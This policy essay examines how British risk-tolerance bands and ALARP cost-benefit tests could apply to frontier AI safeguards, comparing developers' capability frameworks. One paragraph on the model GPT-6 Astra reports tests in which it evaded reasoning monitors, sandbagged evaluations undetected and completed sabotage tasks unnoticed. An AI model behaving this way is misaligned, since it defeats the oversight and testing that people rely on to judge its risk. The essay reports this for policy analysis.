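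HSE similarly concluded from its own work that decisions should reflect the values of society at large, and that experts may consider a precaution adequate when most people do not. After four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993, officials proposed to license companies that run adventure activities. Licensing was normally reserved for things like explosives and nuclear plants, and there had been few past deaths from adventure activities, but a public consultation supported the licences. The rules took effect in 1996.

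The case shows that consultation can reveal values that a calculation leaves out, but also that people consulted after a tragedy may give one vivid accident more weight than larger dangers elsewhere. Public deliberation about AI would work better before a catastrophe, with clear choices for participants to compare. People may struggle to say whether a risk of 1 in 100 million is too high, but they can say whether one accident that kills 1,000 people is worse than twenty that each kill 50. Koessler and colleagues point to public consultation in American nuclear regulation as a precedent, though they consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to define risk thresholds.

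International agreement matters because a British limit alone can't protect Britain. Companies based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observed that these companies are outside Britain's jurisdiction. The risks that each country allows also add up. If ten countries each allowed their own developers a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of killing 1,000 people, the world would face a yearly chance of about 1 in 10,000.

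Nuclear power offers a loose model. Behrens and Özcan explain that the International Atomic Energy Agency writes safety standards, many of them not legally binding, and leaves the detailed thresholds to national regulators. France and the United States have set different thresholds. That is tolerable for reactors, where each country mainly endangers itself and its neighbours, but it would work less well for AI models that people can use or copy anywhere. International negotiations, however, take years and may settle on whatever the least cautious country will accept. According to SCL, the Commons committee therefore insisted that work on a treaty must not delay safeguards at home.

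The work is probably best divided as it was for the Canvey Island figure. Specialists estimated the danger, Parliament discussed their reports, and ministers took responsibility for calling the danger tolerable. For AI, ministers would also need to consult the public on how much weight to give the largest catastrophes, and then try to persuade other governments to adopt compatible limits.

### The British government's response

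The government had not committed itself before the committee reported. In a September letter to the committee, Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, said he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". No existing body could set a limit for all AI. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026), published that month, describes many regulators with some responsibility for harms from AI but none that coordinates them.

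The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, went further on 30 November, twelve days after the Commons report. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* gives his four "guardrails" for an international agreement. People should be able to control AI systems and step in when something goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham also set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

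Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, wrote in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) that its report had set out many of the principles the Prime Minister adopted. The report and those principles do overlap on transparency and independent checks, but none of the four guardrails specifies how much risk is acceptable or who should decide. Governments usually have two months to answer a select committee, so a full reply was not due until January 2027.

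Burnham hopes to conclude a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at the G20 summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. AISI is to publish proposed international technical standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Those standards could describe how to estimate a catastrophic risk, but ministers would still have to decide what level of risk is intolerable.

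## Can dangerous-capability thresholds mark the bands?

HSE's bands sort activities by how likely they are to kill someone. The leading AI developers instead sort their models into levels by capability and attach safeguards to each level. If those levels matched the bands, a regulator could adopt the levels straight away, since developers already test for them.

### What the companies' levels require

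OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches the High threshold if it meaningfully helps a novice with basic technical training create a known threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering process without human intervention.

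OpenAI must secure a High model against theft. For biology and cybersecurity, it also may not release the model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI promised to halt development until it had specified those safeguards. It dropped its old "low" and "medium" levels in 2025 because they played no part in its work.

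In a guide to its legal compliance published that May, OpenAI (2026) still called this framework the foundation of its approach. By August it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Google DeepMind mostly uses a single threshold for each danger, which it calls a Critical Capability Level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that the company links these thresholds to degrees of security against theft, using a scale devised by the research organisation RAND. For misuse, the company describes only safeguards that it "may include".

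Anthropic's policy of May 2025 used AI Safety Levels (ASLs). At ASL-3, safeguards had to make it highly unlikely that people with realistic resources could consistently get information that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic had not yet defined the safeguards for ASL-4. In February 2026 it replaced this policy with one based on safety roadmaps and risk reports. Under the new policy, Anthropic no longer promises to pause if a competitor is close behind.

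| Level | What the developer must do | Closest band | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, below High | Nothing under the framework | Broadly acceptable | HSE would still require cheap improvements |
| OpenAI, High | Secure the model and, for most dangers, "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release | Tolerable if ALARP | No duty to go further once the safeguards are sufficient |
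| OpenAI, Critical | Halt development until it has specified the safeguards | Intolerable | The model stays Critical however far the safeguards reduce the risk |
| Google DeepMind, Critical Capability Level | Apply stronger security and consider safeguards against misuse | Tolerable if ALARP | No firm list of safeguards and no duty to go beyond them |
| Anthropic, ASL-3 (2025 policy) | Make catastrophic help highly unlikely | Tolerable if ALARP | No duty to go further once that is true |

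The largest gap is in the middle band, where British law requires further measures until the next one would be grossly disproportionate. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the planned safeguards and the remaining risk. It can recommend release if it finds the safeguards sufficient. Otherwise, it asks for more, but tries to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

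Suppose one filter lets through 1 attack in 1,000 and another, which costs slightly more, lets through 1 in 10,000. If the first is sufficient, OpenAI's rule allows the company to stop there, whereas the gross-disproportion test would require the second. OpenAI expects to improve its safeguards over time, but it hasn't made that a condition of release. A clause on marginal risk also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards in some circumstances if a rival has released an equally dangerous model without comparable protection.

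### From a capability to a risk

Capability tests deliberately remove many of the obstacles to causing harm with a model. OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and gives it the best available tools, to find out what a determined attacker could get from it. This is a sensible way to measure ability, but it doesn't show how many attackers there are, whether they could get access, or how often the safeguards would stop them.

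A rough formula for the missing steps is:

**yearly chance of an attack = attempts per year × share that get past the safeguards × added chance of success**

The number of attempts depends on who has access to the model and how many of them are willing and able to carry out an attack. The added chance of success is the increase over what the attackers would have without the model. Severity determines which limit applies, because the permitted frequency falls as the number of deaths rises.

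Suppose a model scores 80% on a test of advanced virology, and its help adds 1 in 1,000 to the chance that an attempted attack succeeds and kills 1,000 people. The more lenient limit in the last section allowed such an event once in 100,000 years. Suppose also that one developer is allowed the whole of that limit. The bottom of the middle band is set here at once in 10 million years, because HSE's upper and lower figures for members of the public are also a hundred times apart.

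| How the developer releases the model | Attempts per year | Share that get past the safeguards | Yearly chance of an attack | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes the weights | 2 | All | 1 in 500 | Intolerable |
| Sells access to the public, with filters and monitoring | 2 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 250,000 | Tolerable if ALARP |
| Sells access only to vetted laboratories, with the same safeguards | 1 in 100 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 50 million | Broadly acceptable |

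With these invented numbers, the risk varies by a factor of 100,000 across the rows, although the model and its test score stay the same. Severity can also move a model between bands. If the attack would kill 100,000 people, the upper limit would be 1 in 10 million, so the public service would be intolerable and even the service for vetted laboratories would be in the middle band.

A safeguard rule based only on the score would be too strict for the laboratories or too lax for the published weights. OpenAI partly allows for this by reassessing a model when it significantly changes the terms of access, for example by releasing the weights or letting customers retrain it, and by counting customer vetting as a safeguard. Its framework therefore covers most of the steps in the formula, but it sets no limit to compare the result with.

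### What a laboratory trial left open

The added chance of success is the step closest to what capability tests measure, but even that is hard to estimate. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues had 153 novices attempt a series of laboratory tasks, some with help from AI models and some without. Of those with AI help, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without.

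Those percentages correspond to four people in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from cutting the success rate by more than three-quarters to almost tripling it. Hong and colleagues' own estimate of the uplift also had a wide interval. The trial therefore doesn't show that the models were useless to novices, or that they were dangerous. In the example above, tripling the added chance of success would push the public service over the upper limit.

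A larger trial would be better able to detect an effect. If AI help doubled the success rate from 6.6%, researchers would need about 630 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, roughly four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. But trials like this are slow. This one tested models from mid-2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

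The trial is especially relevant to OpenAI's High threshold in biology, which also concerns help to novices. It shows that even a direct experiment on people may fail to establish whether a model has crossed a threshold defined by its effect on people. OpenAI announced stronger safeguards in June 2025 because its models were approaching the High threshold. The trial doesn't show that this was a mistake, since a company can reasonably take precautions before anyone has measured the danger.

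### GPT-6 Astra: Critical, and on sale

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is the first model the company has classified as Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human intervention. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

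OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out this level for Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It had reached that conclusion only the night before, and it paused any internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security requirements.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the classification on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, so it built another test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and turned an ordinary user account into full control of a hardened operating system.

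OpenAI released the model two days later. The standard version refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks, including demonstrations of how to exploit a flaw, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI gave a small group of testers fuller access and planned to extend this to more defenders later. It made the model refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk.

OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after the first warning. The model was no less capable by then, but OpenAI had changed the safeguards and the terms of access. A model stays at its capability level however good its safeguards are, just as a hiring system stays in the EU's high-risk tier. In practice, the Critical label worked as an instruction to slow down and check. If it had meant intolerable, OpenAI could not have sold Astra.

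OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for completing tasks) on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer, but allowed other work to continue under stricter controls. A year earlier, ailabwatch had pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the company had yet to specify how it would respond to Critical capabilities.

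By September, OpenAI had described that response in words but had not announced a maximum failure rate. Safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious users from developing attacks on critical systems, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own. In one test, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cybersecurity help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About 1 attempt in 12 still got past Astra's own refusals. Other filters and monitors provide further protection, but the announcement didn't say how often an attempt would get past all the safeguards.

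Astra's abilities also weakened one of those safeguards, OpenAI's monitoring of the model's written reasoning for signs of harmful intent. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls this reasoning better than Sol did and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without detection and sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI stresses that these were adversarial tests, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall. But a more capable model can affect several steps of the formula at once, so a safeguard failure rate estimated from an older model may be far too low.

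The safeguards also have drawbacks. OpenAI estimates that monitoring increases computing use by about 20% where it applies. It also acknowledged that the restrictions would prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses in their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI's own rule only required it to decide whether the safeguards were sufficient, whereas the gross-disproportion test would require it to compare drawbacks like these with the risk that each further restriction removes.

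### Nobody has stated an acceptable risk

Like OpenAI, other developers often leave "sufficient" without a number. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, assessed twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria. They adapted the criteria from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and grouped them into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process.

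Each criterion received a score from 0%, if the framework didn't mention it, to 100%, if the framework met the highest possible standard. Firm commitments scored higher than statements about what a company "may" do. Two researchers divided the initial scoring between them, and two others checked the results for consistency.

Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic the highest overall score, 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, and the median was 18%. Scores were especially low for setting a risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company will accept. On this measure, Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16%, xAI 13% and the rest below 10%.

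Companies earned their better scores mostly by describing how severe a harm would have to be. xAI, for example, named more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain attacks. But none of the twelve companies combined severity with a probability, and a risk band needs both. None set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as blocking 99% of attempts to get around them, or showed in advance that its safeguards would keep the remaining risk within its tolerance.

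The percentages deserve some caution. SaferAI's researchers scored companies' written promises, not their conduct, and a company could score well for having a capability threshold even if it set the threshold too high. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Anthropic has since replaced the policy that SaferAI scored. But the finding about whether frameworks state a probability doesn't depend on the scoring, and anyone can check it by reading the frameworks.

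### The defence of capability thresholds

The main argument for capability thresholds, made by Koessler and colleagues, is that developers can measure capabilities now but can't yet estimate risks reliably. Developers can also repeat a capability test on the next model and let outsiders check the result.

Thresholds also let developers respond quickly. OpenAI restricted work on Astra within a day of concluding that the model might be Critical. If the company had first needed an agreed estimate of how many criminals would misuse the model and how much damage they would do, it would probably have acted much later.

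Measuring capabilities is less straightforward than this defence suggests. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench might have reflected its training data, and a perfect score can't show how hard a task the model could manage. OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound, because people may later find better ways to draw out a model's abilities, and it judges all the evidence when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. Astra's undetected underperformance is a more serious problem, since a model that could do this of its own accord might appear to be below a threshold it had crossed. OpenAI's framework calls for a cautious upper estimate in such cases, which is no longer a simple measurement.

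Capability thresholds also depend on judgements about risk, because a company that decides which abilities need which safeguards has decided, at least roughly, how much danger it will accept. Stelling and colleagues point out that leaving this judgement implicit makes it hard for outsiders to examine. An explicit tolerance would also make it easier to notice when a company relaxes its standards. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded those for cybersecurity. The final version of the framework, published the following month, left the thresholds out.

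*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, April 2026) distinguishes three kinds of problem: a lack of scientific consensus, conflicts with established risk management methods, and failures to carry out what people already agree on. In standard risk management, an organisation decides how much risk is acceptable before it identifies and analyses particular risks. It then compares the results with its criteria and reduces the risks that are too high. The paper warns that AI safety practices often depart from established methods like this and may even undermine them.

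Estimating how many attackers will misuse a model is mainly a scientific problem. Ziosi and colleagues note that methods for anticipating misuse are immature, partly because a model's abilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. An AI developer or a government could state an acceptable risk by judgement, as HSE did in setting its limits, without waiting for better science. Listing the ways people might misuse a model is also possible now, though Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations don't do this systematically. Their paper does not propose solutions.

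### Using a capability to trigger a risk assessment

A regulator could use capability tests to decide which models need a risk estimate. It would derive the capability threshold from the limits of the bands, as Koessler and colleagues suggest, and set it low enough that the risk from models below it was unlikely to exceed the upper limit, even with generous access. When a model crossed the threshold, its developer would have to apply the formula to its planned release. The result would place the release in a band, and the usual duties of that band would apply.

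Using a threshold to trigger a full assessment would spare developers from fully assessing every minor model, and regulators could still act on a test result before anyone had completed a risk estimate. The developer would have to repeat the assessment whenever it published the weights, gave the model new tools or learned that a safeguard had failed, even if the model had not changed. Models below the threshold would still need any cheap safeguards, as activities in HSE's lowest band do.

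OpenAI has moved some way in this direction. The safety reviews it described in November 2026 consider a model's "capabilities and access", so they include access, which a test score doesn't measure. The company has also introduced safety cases. But it calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

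The weakness of the combined scheme is that its risk estimates can have large errors. The public service in the example has an estimated risk of 1 in 250,000. If each of the three numbers in the formula could be ten times too high or too low, the true risk could be anywhere from 1 in 250 to 1 in 250 million, a range that covers all three bands. A regulator that used the most pessimistic figures would forbid the service, while one that used the central estimate would permit it subject to ALARP.

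Still, the calculation would show the developer which estimate to improve. It could pay independent testers to attack the filters, or restrict access until it had better evidence. Some safeguards would be worth adding at any plausible level of risk. If the chance of the attack were 1 in 250,000 and a $10,000 improvement halved it, the improvement would avert 0.002 expected deaths a year. At $10 million per death, that reduction is worth $20,000 a year, so the developer should make the improvement even without a disproportion factor. With a factor of 10, it would have to make it even if the risk were ten times lower than estimated.

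For the most dangerous abilities, a regulator could presume that the risk is intolerable until the developer shows otherwise. OpenAI's Critical level comes close to this, except that OpenAI decides when the evidence is good enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A fixed limit of that kind would set the boundary of the top band by capability itself. That would make sense for a model so capable that nobody could trust any safeguard to contain it, because restricting access or adding filters would no longer reliably lower the risk.

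## Which costs and benefits count when the harm could be catastrophic?

Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $200 million a year and halves the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. It averts five expected deaths a year, worth $50 million at $10 million each. If costs and benefits had equal weight, the developer could refuse the safeguard, because it costs four times its benefit. A disproportion factor of 10 requires the developer to spend up to ten times the benefit, or $500 million, so it must adopt the safeguard. At that factor, the developer would have to adopt it even if it averted only two expected deaths a year.

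The result depends heavily on the estimated probabilities. If the safeguard lowered the chance by only a hundredth as much, it would avert 0.05 deaths a year, worth $500,000. The ceiling at a factor of 10 would be $5 million, and the developer could refuse. Estimates of AI risk could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. (A 1 in 1,000 chance of 10,000 deaths is also far above the illustrative limits on societal risk given earlier, under which the developer could not plead cost at all. The example sets those limits aside to show how the comparison works.)

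The cost is open to dispute too. Suppose the developer reached $200 million by adding up four items:

| Item | Claimed yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Engineers and specialist reviewers | $30 million |
| Computing | $50 million |
| Sales lost because the safeguard blocks harmless requests | $40 million |
| Income lost because new models come out later | $80 million |

At a disproportion factor of 10, the developer must adopt the safeguard even if all four cost items count. At a factor of 3, the ceiling is $150 million, so the developer may refuse if all four count, but not if the regulator rejects the claimed cost of delay.

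### Engineers and computers

Engineers' salaries clearly count as part of the cost of installing and running a safeguard, but they may understate the burden, since Asquith's test covers time and trouble as well as money. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewriting of Anthropic's safety policy, described the work needed to stop people from extracting help with chemical and biological weapons. The company had to build filters into its products and keep them working as the products changed. It also had to deal with complaints about blocked requests, decide which customers to exempt, and make sure that partners selling its models used the same filters. Many of the people it needed had other priorities. Karnofsky was unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

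Some of this work arguably shouldn't count as a cost, because a developer would do it anyway. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Such repairs make a dangerous model harder to steal, but they also protect the company's trade secrets. HSE subtracts a firm's own savings from the cost, so the developer should count only what it spends beyond its own commercial needs.

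Computing counts as a cost because chips that check conversations can't serve customers at the same time. If the developer has spare chips, the extra cost is mainly electricity. If it is short of chips, the cost is the income those chips would have earned, which the developer can't count again as lost sales. Computing also gets cheaper, so a developer that rejects a safeguard because of its computing cost should repeat the calculation regularly.

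### Lost sales and delay

HSE accepts lost business as a cost when a measure permanently slows production, and a filter that drives away customers has a similar effect. The loss is smaller than the missing revenue because the developer no longer pays to serve those customers. It would also be odd to count lost revenue as a cost when it comes from the people the filter is meant to exclude.

The cost of delay is harder to assess. If HSE treated an AI developer like an oil company that stops production to fit a valve, the developer could claim little more than interest on its postponed income. At 5% a year, the interest on $10 billion postponed by six weeks would be about $58 million. But a model, unlike oil, goes out of date. If a new model would lead the market for six months, and rivals kept to their own schedules, a six-week delay would permanently remove almost a quarter of that lead. Mathur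 reports that Amodei made this point about Anthropic's decision to postpone training its next model, calling six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

The argument for leaving these losses out is that customers who can't buy the delayed model will mostly buy a rival's, so society loses far less than the company does. If a regulator required the same safeguard of every developer at the same time, the company would avoid most of this loss too. If a developer's rivals are under the same duty, its estimate of lost sales should therefore reflect that.

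Developers may also overestimate what a delay costs them. Amodei wrote that setbacks in launching models had caused "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Yet Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news of its latest postponement. One day's trading is weak evidence, and other news may have moved the price, but investors evidently didn't see the delay as a disaster.

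### Harmless requests and patients

A safeguard also burdens people outside the company. A biology filter may block a student's homework question or a researcher's work on a vaccine. HSE does not normally count such inconvenience. That rule is sensible for closing a road while a company repairs its pipeline, but people could lose much more when a safeguard restricts a general-purpose model. Amodei began his career as a biologist looking for treatments for major diseases, and came to think that AI would be the most effective way to speed up that work.

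The case against counting such benefits is that they are easy to claim. A developer that could weigh every possible cure against every safeguard could justify refusing almost anything. Koessler and colleagues raise a similar problem about risks, and suggest that a risk threshold might cover only first-order effects, such as attacks by people who misuse a model, and leave out indirect ones, such as harm to workers whom AI replaces. A regulator that excludes indirect harms should also exclude indirect benefits.

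Deaths are different from inconvenience. HSE's rule for the extractor fan, which subtracts any risk moved to other people from the benefit, could cover some of the deaths a safeguard causes. Suppose the $200 million safeguard averts five deaths from attacks but causes four by obstructing medical work. The net benefit is one death averted, so at $10 million per death and a factor of 10, the ceiling is $100 million and the developer may refuse. If the regulator instead counted the four deaths as a $40 million cost, the total cost would be $240 million, below the $500 million ceiling, and the developer would have to adopt the safeguard. Subtracting the deaths is fairer, because otherwise the disproportion factor would make an attack victim's life worth ten times a patient's.

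The developer would still need evidence for the four deaths. If a model would lead to a drug that saves 1,000 lives a year, getting the drug six weeks late would mean about 115 more deaths. But drugs also need laboratory work, clinical trials and approval, so holding back the model for six weeks might delay the drug by much less. The developer also has to account for the progress that older models and ordinary research would make without the new model. In *The AI Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones studied how much existential risk people should accept in return for faster growth. An extension of that paper allows for a pause to work on safety and for growth from sources other than advanced AI. Including that other growth weakens the case for accepting high risks.

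### When everyone could die

If each of eight billion lives is valued at $10 million, a safeguard that cuts the chance of human extinction by one in a million is worth $80 billion. Anthropic raised about that much in November 2026 in the largest initial public offering on record, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. With a gross-disproportion factor of 10, the most a developer could be required to spend on the safeguard is $800 billion.

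A number this large can outweigh every cost discussed so far. At the same factor, the $200 million safeguard would pass if it lowered the chance of extinction by one in four billion. Nobody could show whether it achieves so small a reduction. A developer that accepted the arithmetic would therefore have to adopt almost any safeguard for which somebody could plausibly explain how it might reduce the risk.

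The $10 million figure is American, and most people are much poorer than Americans. At that value, a one-in-a-million reduction in risk is worth $10 per person. If the average person in the world would pay only $2, the total would still be $16 billion, so using a lower value doesn't solve the problem.

Counting people not yet born raises the total by an amount that depends on the discount rate. About 130 million babies are born each year. If that continued for 6,000 years and every future life counted fully, the total would include almost 800 billion more people, and the one-in-a-million reduction would be worth about $8 trillion. If the regulator instead discounted future lives at 1.5% a year, HSE's 2003 rate for health and safety benefits, births continuing forever at today's rate would count as only about 8.7 billion lives. The reduction would then be worth about $170 billion, roughly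 double its value when counting only people alive today.

Some argue that future people should count fully, because a life matters just as much whenever it is lived, and extinction would prevent all future lives. Others reply that never being born deprives nobody of anything. *Longtermism's Limited Role*, by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, gives regulators a more practical reason for caution about counting future people fully. Longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, want governments to do more to prevent catastrophes. But Shulman and Thornley point out that one of longtermists' main arguments also implies that governments should reduce the risk of existential catastrophe even if people alive today had to make extreme sacrifices, and democratic governments can't base policy on that.

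### Does ALARP ease the problem?

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe the same difficulty in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, their paper on AI safety cases. They write that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear infinite. They argue that ALARP eases this "conundrum" because whoever is responsible for the risk may deploy the system once reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement gained.

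ALARP helps by directing attention to what each safeguard achieves, so a developer doesn't have to eliminate the risk before proceeding. But the benefit of each safeguard still depends on how severe the harm would be. If the severity is infinite, any reduction in the probability of the harm is worth an infinite amount, and no finite cost can be disproportionate to it. A finite value of $10 million per life still makes the benefit enormous, and the disproportion factor makes the problem worse by multiplying that benefit by ten. A developer can stop adding safeguards only if somebody has first limited the value assigned to the catastrophe or rejected some of the claimed reductions as too speculative, and ALARP provides no method for doing either.

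The economist Martin Weitzman analysed a related problem in climate policy in 2009. He showed that if extreme outcomes do not become unlikely fast enough as they become more severe, the amount people should pay to avoid them can have no upper limit. If an economist then imposes a limit, that limit largely determines the answer. William Nordhaus and other economists replied that this result needs special assumptions. Weitzman thought economists should admit that their calculations are much less reliable when catastrophe is possible, but he did not conclude that society should spend everything it has on the climate.

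If AI accidents that kill 1,000 people have a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, they account for 0.1 expected deaths a year. If accidents ten times as deadly are always half as likely, each tenfold increase in severity multiplies the expected deaths by five, so accidents that kill a billion people account for about 1,560 a year. Nearly all the expected harm in this example comes from events that nobody has observed, so a small change in the assumptions about them would affect the total more than everything known about smaller accidents.

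Action can still be justified under uncertainty this large. Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on reducing catastrophic risk, even if effects on the distant future are ignored. For example, at $10 million per life, cutting the chance that a catastrophe kills all of the roughly 340 million Americans by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $3.4 trillion.

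Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, reached a similar conclusion about AI. He notes that during the Covid-19 pandemic the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its national income to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the catastrophic risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US national income per person. If the danger were spread over two decades, Jones estimates that spending 5% of national income each year could be justified, depending on how effectively the spending reduced the risk. In most of the scenarios he modelled, spending at least 1% a year, or roughly $300 billion for the United States, was justified even if future generations were given no weight.

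Jones's estimates are sensitive to their assumptions. *Preventing the terminator scenario*, an investment newsletter's summary, puts them as high as 29.5% of national income a year if people also value the lives of their children and grandchildren. DT Next reports that Jones at first thought the question too open-ended for standard economics. His work is a good argument for spending far more on AI safety overall, but it doesn't show whether a particular company must adopt a particular filter.

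For that decision, it may be better not to put a price on extinction. If two safeguards both reduce the chance of extinction, the value placed on humanity scales both benefits equally, so it doesn't affect which safeguard does more per dollar. A government could set an overall level of effort, as Jones suggests, and expect developers to start with the safeguards that reduce the risk most for their cost. Developers would still have to estimate how well each safeguard works. The upper limit would determine whether the remaining risk of extinction is low enough.

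### Ground lost to a less careful rival

A developer can also use very large numbers against a safeguard. Suppose it argues that delaying its next model would let a less careful rival take the lead, which would raise the chance of extinction by one in a million. By the same arithmetic, the delay would do $80 billion of harm.

A filter that only makes attackers switch to a rival's unfiltered model moves the risk without removing it. It is reasonable to count this effect if it is real. In the $200 million example, suppose four of the five deaths would happen anyway because attackers switched models. The safeguard would then avert only one death a year, and the developer could refuse it even at a disproportion factor of 10. The regulator should treat switching as a reduction in the safeguard's benefit, not as a cost to the developer.

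The main reason to leave out rivals' carelessness is that every developer can point to it, so a regulator that excused one AI company on that ground would have to excuse its rivals too. Similarly, the National Coal Board could not have excused an unsupported roadway by arguing that its miners would otherwise work in a more dangerous pit.

### How small additions become a large risk

Developers often express the competitor argument in terms of marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to a chosen baseline, usually the models already available. This comparison can be sensible. If people can already download a model that gives certain dangerous instructions, blocking the same instructions in a new model may frustrate users without protecting anyone. Koessler and colleagues also use a "but-for" test from law, under which a model causes a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it.

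But small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose a regulator allows any release that raises the existing risk by no more than 10%, measured against a baseline that includes every earlier release. After 25 releases that each add the full 10%, the risk is almost eleven times what it was at the start, although every developer has followed the rule.

Marginal risk can be zero while the total risk is intolerable. Suppose five companies publish equally dangerous models that together create a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a catastrophic attack. If one company withdrew its model, attackers would use one of the other four, so each company could truthfully say that it adds no risk. A similar problem arises when two fires merge and destroy a house that either would have burned down alone. American courts have generally held each person who started a fire liable.

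A regulator could avoid the growing total by fixing the baseline at, say, the risk before any of these models existed. It could also set a limit for the whole industry and divide it among the developers. Marginal risk would still help show whether a particular safeguard achieves anything, but a low marginal risk couldn't make the total acceptable.

Risks can also add up inside a single company. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' safety frameworks tend to have separate criteria for each danger and often none for the total risk. A model might therefore meet the criteria for biological weapons, cyberattacks and sabotage even though the combined risk was too high.

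### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic made the competitor argument part of its rules on 24 February 2026. In its earlier policy, it had promised not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't provide those safeguards, as Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. However, a footnote in the earlier policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection.

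Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the general promise with three that depend on its competitors:

- If Anthropic has or is about to have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It may stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
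- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will match their overall protection, and will delay if necessary to do so.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at a similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

For now, "highly capable" means able to fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. The promises to delay don't cover what may be the most likely situation, in which several companies are closely matched and at least one is careless. Anthropic still promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. It also publishes safety goals, but says they are not hard commitments.

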